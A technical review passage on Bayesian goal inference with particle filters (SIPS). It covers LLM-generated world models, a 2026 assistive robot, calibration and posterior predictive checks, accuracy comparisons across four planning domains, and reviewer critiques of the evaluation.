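In five versions of the gem maze, the system's correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, about as high as those between two halves of the human participants. The o3 model did slightly better in two versions but scored only 0.52 when the rules allowed players to reuse keys. In one maze, reusable keys made a second gem as likely as the first. People and the full system took this into account, while the other models rated the first gem as more likely.

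Here the guarantees of Bayesian inference hold for the model that Gemini wrote, which may be wrong. Ying and colleagues kept asking for new versions until one ran without errors, but such a program can still describe the wrong game. They also used a single model for each problem, so the probabilities don't reflect uncertainty about the rules. The tasks had explicit rules and simple grids, which made mistakes in the model less likely.

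A particle filter can fail completely when a generated model is slightly wrong, because every particle may then conflict with the observations. When too little weight remains, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) adds new particles that fit the observations. This keeps the filter running but could hide that the model needs correcting.

### Systems from 2026

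The closest recent system to the methods described here is the robot assistant in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, in which a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, proposes the goals. The robot runs many copies of the request in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then decides whether it has enough proposals by estimating their coverage:

C = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals proposed exactly once. The robot stops when C reaches 0.95, for example after 20 proposals with only one such goal. C estimates the probability that the language model's next proposal is already on the list, so it can be high even if the model never proposes the person's goal.

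Each goal starts with a weight equal to its share of the proposals. The robot then increases the weights of goals whose movements match the direction of the person's joystick. It caps each weight at 0.95, which departs from Bayes' rule but makes it easier to notice a change of mind. If the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal, the robot stops helping and returns full control to the person, which is sensible when the person's actual goal is missing from the proposals.

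Unlike open-ended SIPS, this system doesn't check whether new goals explain the person's earlier joystick movements. The past affects new goals only through a list of completed and rejected goals in the language model's prompt. This saves time, but the robot may propose a goal that the person's earlier movements already made unlikely.

Twelve people tried the robot on tabletop tasks. They completed the tasks about as often and as quickly as when they controlled the arm without help, but spent less time using the joystick. Eleven of them preferred the system to the three alternatives. The study tested the whole system, including its ability to learn new movements from corrections, so it doesn't show how much the particle filter contributed.

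Other recent systems use language models without particles. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then rates how well the prediction matches what the person did. Because the robot considers every candidate, it can't lose one through resampling, but the ratings only approximate likelihoods. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce hypotheses and their probabilities directly. This avoids planning for each hypothesis, but the observer has no separate likelihoods to check when the answer looks wrong.

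## Checking whether the inferred goals can be trusted

An observer that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the blue gem being the agent's goal may be wrong because the filter approximates the observer's model badly (sampling error) or because the model doesn't describe the agent (model error). Adding particles reduces only the sampling error. Simulated agents are enough to measure sampling error, but measuring model error requires behaviour that the observer's model didn't produce.

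### Comparing the filter with a trusted answer

The most direct check for sampling error is a case small enough to solve in another way. With the group's later agent model, the observer can list every goal and compute exact probabilities. The noisy A* search in the original SIPS makes that impractical, but brute-force simulation works nearly as well on a short path:

1. Pick a small maze and a path of about six steps. Give the goals unequal priors, because equal ones hide mistakes in how the program handles the prior.
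2. For each goal, simulate 100,000 agents without any filtering and average the likelihood of the observations.
3. Multiply each average by the goal's prior and normalise, which gives the reference probabilities.
4. Run the filter 50 times on the same path. Compare its average answer with the reference and record the spread.

If one simulated agent in 100 follows the path, the estimate for that goal comes from about 1,000 matches and has a relative error of about 3 per cent. The path should be long enough to trigger resampling, or the check will miss errors in the resampling code.

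For larger problems, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, compare an algorithm with a slower one that the user trusts, which could be the same filter with far more particles. They measure the difference with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For goals alone it is

D = Σ (p(g) − q(g)) · ln(p(g) / q(g))

where p(g) is the trusted probability and q(g) is the filter's probability averaged over many runs. For whole plans, nobody can calculate q directly, so their method estimates it by simulating how the algorithm could have reached a given result. On average the estimate errs on the high side. Cusumano-Towner (2016), in *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming*, had already derived a similar bound, which also depends on the accuracy of the trusted sampler.

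Averaging over runs can hide large errors in individual runs. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.6 for yellow and 0.4 for blue, and the filter reports certainty about yellow in 60 per cent of runs and certainty about blue in the rest. D is then zero, although every run is badly wrong. An assistant acts on one run, so the observer also needs to know how much the results vary between runs.

### Repeating runs and doubling the particles

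Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much the estimates vary, and doubling the number of particles, k, helps reveal bias. With enough particles, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/k, so doubling k roughly halves it. If the average probability of blue rises from 0.60 to 0.66 when k doubles, about another 0.06 of bias remains, and the correct value is probably near 0.72.

The change has to be larger than the noise. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.15 before doubling and 0.11 after it, and the observer makes 20 runs of each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.04, so a change of 0.06 is only suggestive.

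The filter's estimate of the evidence is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka give an example in which a sampler's proposals miss one of the posterior's two peaks. The evidence estimates suggested that the sampler had nearly converged, while their divergence measure detected the missing peak. A filter that misses a goal with half the posterior probability underestimates the log evidence by only ln 2, or 0.69, which is easy to overlook.

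### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, warn against judging an algorithm by whether it recovers one known answer. An agent that wants the blue gem may begin exactly as an agent that wants the yellow one would, and a correct filter should then favour yellow. They use many simulated cases instead. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, extended the method to discrete quantities such as goals. Applied to SIPS, it could work like this:

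1. Draw a goal from the prior, simulate an agent with that goal, and add the observation noise that the model assumes.
2. Run the filter on these observations and draw nine particles from the result, with chances proportional to weight.
3. Compute a test quantity for the true hypothesis and for each of the nine particles. A good choice is the likelihood of the observations given the hypothesised path.
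4. Count how many of the nine values are below the true one. This count is the rank, from 0 to 9. If there are ties, choose at random among the tied positions.
5. Repeat this 200 times and draw a histogram of the ranks.

If the filter samples correctly, the true hypothesis is one more draw from the same posterior, so each rank should occur about 20 times. Counts between about 10 and 32 are consistent with chance, using the 99 per cent range that Talts and colleagues use.

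Random tie-breaking lets the check be used for goals, which have no natural order. Suppose the test quantity is 1 if the goal is blue and 0 otherwise, the true goal is blue, and six of the nine particles are blue. Three particles have values below the true goal's value and six have values equal to it, so the rank is a random whole number from 3 to 9.

The shape of the histogram helps identify the problem. A U shape means that the filter is overconfident on average. Degeneracy tends to produce this shape because, if all nine particles are copies of one hypothesis, the true value is usually above or below all of them. A hump in the middle means that the filter is too uncertain, and a slope means that it is biased in one direction.

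The test quantity should depend on the observations. Modrák and colleagues point out that a program that always returned the prior would pass any check that used only the goals. It would fail a check that used the likelihood as the test quantity, because the true path nearly always fits the observations better than paths drawn from the prior.

Two simpler checks on the goal probabilities also fail to detect when a method learns nothing from the agent's actions. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021), a guide to comparing statistical hypotheses, uses the fact that correct posterior probabilities equal the prior when averaged over cases simulated from the model. It applies this check to two hypotheses, but the check works equally well for three gems. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) describes a calibration check. For example, when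 a hypothesis gets a probability of 0.8, it should be true in 80 per cent of those cases. The full-planning baseline in the gem maze would pass both checks by giving each gem a probability of one third throughout.

An observer may also want to know whether the filter is reliable for the agent it is watching now. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) starts from the posterior for the real data instead of the prior. After ten real steps, for example, the observer draws a goal and plan from the filter, simulates ten more steps, and runs the filter on all 20. The ranks should again be uniform. This check can reveal errors that cancel out over the whole prior, such as lowering yellow's probability too slowly in some situations and too quickly in others.

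The computation is slow because inference runs inside a loop of simulations. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains that every simulated continuation needs a new set of posterior draws. At the published speeds, 200 ordinary calibration runs would take about an hour in the gem maze and more than a day for Intrusion Detection.

### Checking the model against a real path

A filter can pass all these calibration checks and still infer the wrong goals for real agents, because the checks use agents simulated from its own model. Posterior predictive checks compare the model with real behaviour. The observer draws goals from the filter's posterior, simulates new paths for them from the start, and compares those paths with the real one on features such as length, keys used and number of reversals. If the real agent turned back four times and hardly any simulated agent turns back more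 than once, the mismatch suggests a problem with the model or the inferred goals.

According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a passed check isn't enough to validate the result, and a failed check may mean either that the inference is inaccurate or that the simulator can't produce the data. The observer can try to tell which by repeating the check with many more particles. If the mismatch remains and the filter passes its calibration checks, the agent model is the more likely cause.

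Säilynoja and colleagues add that such checks can be too optimistic because they use the same data twice. An online observer can avoid this by recording the probability of each action before the agent takes it.

### Accuracy in four domains

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how often SIPS found the true goal in four domains: the gem maze, Block Words, Taxi, and Intrusion Detection. In Taxi, a taxi has to carry a passenger across a small grid, and there are three possible goals. Intrusion Detection is the server-attack task, which has 20 possible goals.

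The researchers generated efficient paths with ordinary A* and inefficient ones with the SIPS agent model. They recorded each method's answer a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along each path. All goals had equal priors, and SIPS ran with ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation.

The experiments compared the inference method with two versions of the full-planning baseline from inverse reinforcement learning. The unbiased version sampled states from the whole state space when computing its values. The oracle version sampled only states that appeared in the test paths, which no online observer could know in advance. The supplement adds a comparison with the plan-cost model from plan recognition as planning.

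This table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first on the inefficient paths, at the three points in order.

| Method | Taxi | Gem maze | Block Words | Intrusion Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 0.46, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.58, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Unbiased baseline | 0.33, 0.42, 0.92 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.47, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Oracle baseline | 0.38, 0.46, 0.79 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.77, 0.93 | 0.92, 1.00, 1.00 |
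| Plan-cost model | 0.33, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

The plan-cost model ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in 19 of 24 comparisons across both kinds of path and all three points. SIPS did better in three, and two were ties. However, the plan-cost model took much longer to run than SIPS.

SIPS beat the unbiased baseline almost everywhere except late in Taxi, where the small state space let the baseline plan properly. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explained that SIPS "can suffer from particle collapse", while the baseline's inference is exact if its value estimates are good. They suggested more particles, rejuvenation or better resampling as remedies. SIPS had mixed results against the oracle baseline.

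Most of these domains allow no irreversible failure, so the scores provide little evidence about how SIPS performs when failure is irreversible, which is where its advantage is clearest. The datasets were also small. The reported averages and standard deviations for the inefficient gem-maze paths are consistent with 20 paths for SIPS and 30 for the plan-cost model, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same set of paths.

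### Ranking first and being probable

The average probability on the true goal gives a different picture of the same inefficient paths.

| Method | Taxi | Gem maze | Block Words | Intrusion Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 0.43, 0.51, 0.62 | 0.35, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.89, 0.96 | 0.52, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Unbiased baseline | 0.34, 0.33, 0.79 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
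| Oracle baseline | 0.35, 0.48, 0.81 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.43 | 0.19, 0.29, 0.45 | 0.09, 0.23, 0.52 |
| Plan-cost model | 0.33, 0.35, 0.53 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.77, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.99, 1.00 |

Halfway through the Taxi paths, the plan-cost model ranked the true goal first every time but gave it an average probability of only 0.35. Ranking measures only whether the true goal is the most probable, so probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 score the same as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. An assistant that waits for 90 per cent confidence would help only in the second case.

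A high average probability can also mislead. Halfway through the inefficient Intrusion Detection paths, the SIPS average is 0.80, but the standard deviation is 0.41, which fits the earlier pattern of near-certainty in a wrong goal. A calibration check would probably have revealed such overconfidence.

The Brier score penalises confident mistakes. It adds up the squared errors over all the goals:

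B = Σ (P(g) − y(g))²

where y(g) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. A method that is certain every time and wrong in one case out of five scores 0.40, where lower is better. One that always gives the true goal 0.52 and spreads the rest evenly over 19 others scores 0.24. By this measure the oracle baseline could well have beaten SIPS on Intrusion Detection at the three-quarter point, despite its lower average probability.

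### The charge of circular evaluation

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that the evaluation was circular because the inefficient paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. Success on those paths therefore couldn't show that the model describes other agents. The reviewer expected very different results if, say, the agent searched depth-first while the observer assumed breadth-first search. Another reviewer wanted tests with mismatched settings and a study with people.

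Calibration checks use paths from the assumed model because those paths are suitable for measuring sampling error, though not model error.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accepted the point and ran SIPS on paths from agents with other settings, from a Boltzmann agent and from five people. Two reviewers raised their scores as a result. They also promised more domains and comparisons with other methods, but the published mismatch tests evaluate only SIPS, and only in the gem maze and Block Words.

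The area chair recommended accepting the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues if it explicitly acknowledged model misspecification as a limitation, and noted that the new results were hard to evaluate in such a short reply. The published paper discusses misspecification alongside the experiments. Its limitations section covers finite sets of goals, hierarchies of goals, random events and infinite action spaces, but not the problem of an unknown planner.

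### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

The supplement lets us separate the effect of a wrong assumption from the difficulty of the behaviour itself. Each row of this table describes an agent that differs from the standard SIPS agent in one setting. The scores measure how often SIPS ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point.

| Agent | Observer assumes the right setting | Observer keeps the standard setting |
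|---|---|---|
| Gem maze, average budget of 8 states (q = 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Gem maze, average budget of 19 states (r = 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gem maze, walking-distance heuristic | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Block Words, average budget of 8 states (q = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Block Words, average budget of 19 states (r = 1) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Block Words, goal-count heuristic | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The goal-count heuristic only counts the goal conditions the agent has yet to meet, so it gives little guidance. In the main paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly attribute the score of 0.43 to the agent's highly random behaviour, which makes its goal hard to infer. A result in the supplement supports this explanation, because the score was only 0.37 when the observer correctly assumed that the agent used this heuristic.

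Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the same explanation for agents with q = 0.8, but the supplement supports it less well in that case. In the gem maze, an observer who assumed the right value of q scored 0.73, the same as the main paper reports for the standard agent. The drop to 0.53 therefore seems to come mainly from assuming the wrong value.

The opposite mistake with the heuristic was much more damaging. When the Block Words agent used the standard heuristic and the observer assumed goal-count, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.33. The 0.43 in the main paper does not show this. The result suggests that a very poor model of the agent's heuristic seriously harms goal inference, though the supplement leaves open whether observers need a good one.

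Small differences in these tests mean little, since the supplement reports the standard Block Words setting four times, with scores of 0.77, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.87. With exact inference, a model with the right assumption should on average rank the true goal first at least as often as a model with a wrong one, so the two rows where the wrong assumption did better probably reflect chance or sampling error.

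The main paper also says that accuracy can improve when the agent plans better than the observer assumes, citing a score of 0.90 for an agent that uses the walking-distance heuristic. In the supplement, 0.90 is the score when the observer assumes that heuristic too. When the observer doesn't, the score is 0.80, slightly below the 0.83 in the same comparison when the agent uses the standard heuristic and the observer assumes it.

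### What five people can show

SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in Block Words on paths from five people. The figures were 58% and 82% on paths from Boltzmann agents, and 80% in both domains on optimal paths.

The five people were pilot subjects from MIT. The researchers told them which goal to pursue, and the subjects chose each action from a list. Each person did 15 tasks per domain, covering every gem in five mazes and every word in three Block Words problems.

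These results show that SIPS can work on behaviour its own model did not generate, since its accuracy exceeds the 0.33 and 0.20 expected from guessing. They can't show how much accuracy varies between people. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10, a 95 per cent interval around the gem-maze score would run from about 0.67 to 0.91. More tasks from the same five people would not narrow this interval much.

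The tests also provide little evidence about human mistakes. The researchers recorded a path once the person had reached the goal, and people could give up if the goal was out of reach, so the data probably contain no irreversible failures. One reviewer asked whether the participants had backtracked or planned well, but the paper doesn't include an answer. It also doesn't include the plan-cost model's results on the same paths. If the participants were nearly optimal, that model might have done better.

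### Later comparisons

There are no known independent replications of the SIPS accuracy tests, and no known direct comparisons with SIPS published in 2025 or 2026, although some may exist.

*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard datasets carry the biases of the planners that generated them. As a stricter test, the researchers generated five plans for each goal and measured how many of those plans a recogniser matched to the right goal. In their block-stacking example, with half of the actions hidden, a leading method that tracks facts every plan must achieve identified the right goal for only one plan in five.

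Their overall figures are harder to interpret. With half of the actions visible, the method's precision (the share of its selected goals that were correct) fell from 91 to 54 per cent as they required it to succeed on more of the five plans. A stricter requirement can only lower this score, so the fall doesn't by itself prove planner bias. Testing SIPS on several plans per goal would still show whether it depends on the routes one planner tends to produce.

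Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they have the same name. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports 91.1 per cent accuracy but only 39.0 per cent precision on a block-stacking task with 20 goals. Abdelwahed and colleagues define accuracy as the share of goals that a method correctly labels true or false. By that definition, a method that picks one wrong goal out of 20 still labels 18 correctly and scores 90 per cent, whereas the SIPS papers would count the same answer as entirely wrong.

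### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one path give different answers | Too few particles, or weight on only a few | Add particles, improve the proposal, or sum out the search budget |
| The average answer shifts when k doubles | Bias from a small sample, or a goal that most runs miss | Divide particles evenly among goals and keep doubling |
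| A goal stays at zero although later actions favour it | Goal loss | Reserve particles for each goal, or use goal moves |
| Effective sample size is high but the average likelihood drops | Every particle mispredicted the agent | Try new goals and plans; if they fail too, add another kind of mistake or belief to the model |
| The rank histogram is U-shaped | Overconfidence, often from degeneracy | Add particles and check whether any observation counts twice |
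| Goal probabilities, averaged over simulated agents, differ from the prior | An error in the weights, the prior or an acceptance ratio | Compare with brute-force simulation in a small maze with unequal priors |
| Probabilities barely move as the agent acts | Unfinished planning, or too much noise in the model | Let value estimates converge and refit the noise settings |
| The true goal ranks first but never becomes probable | A model that treats the agent as too erratic | Refit β or the search noise to recorded behaviour |
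| The filter passes on simulated paths but fails on real ones | Model error | Change the heuristic first, then the search budget |
| After a failed attempt, the observer switches to a goal the agent can still reach | A model that assumes every plan succeeds | Use partial plans from a short-sighted search |
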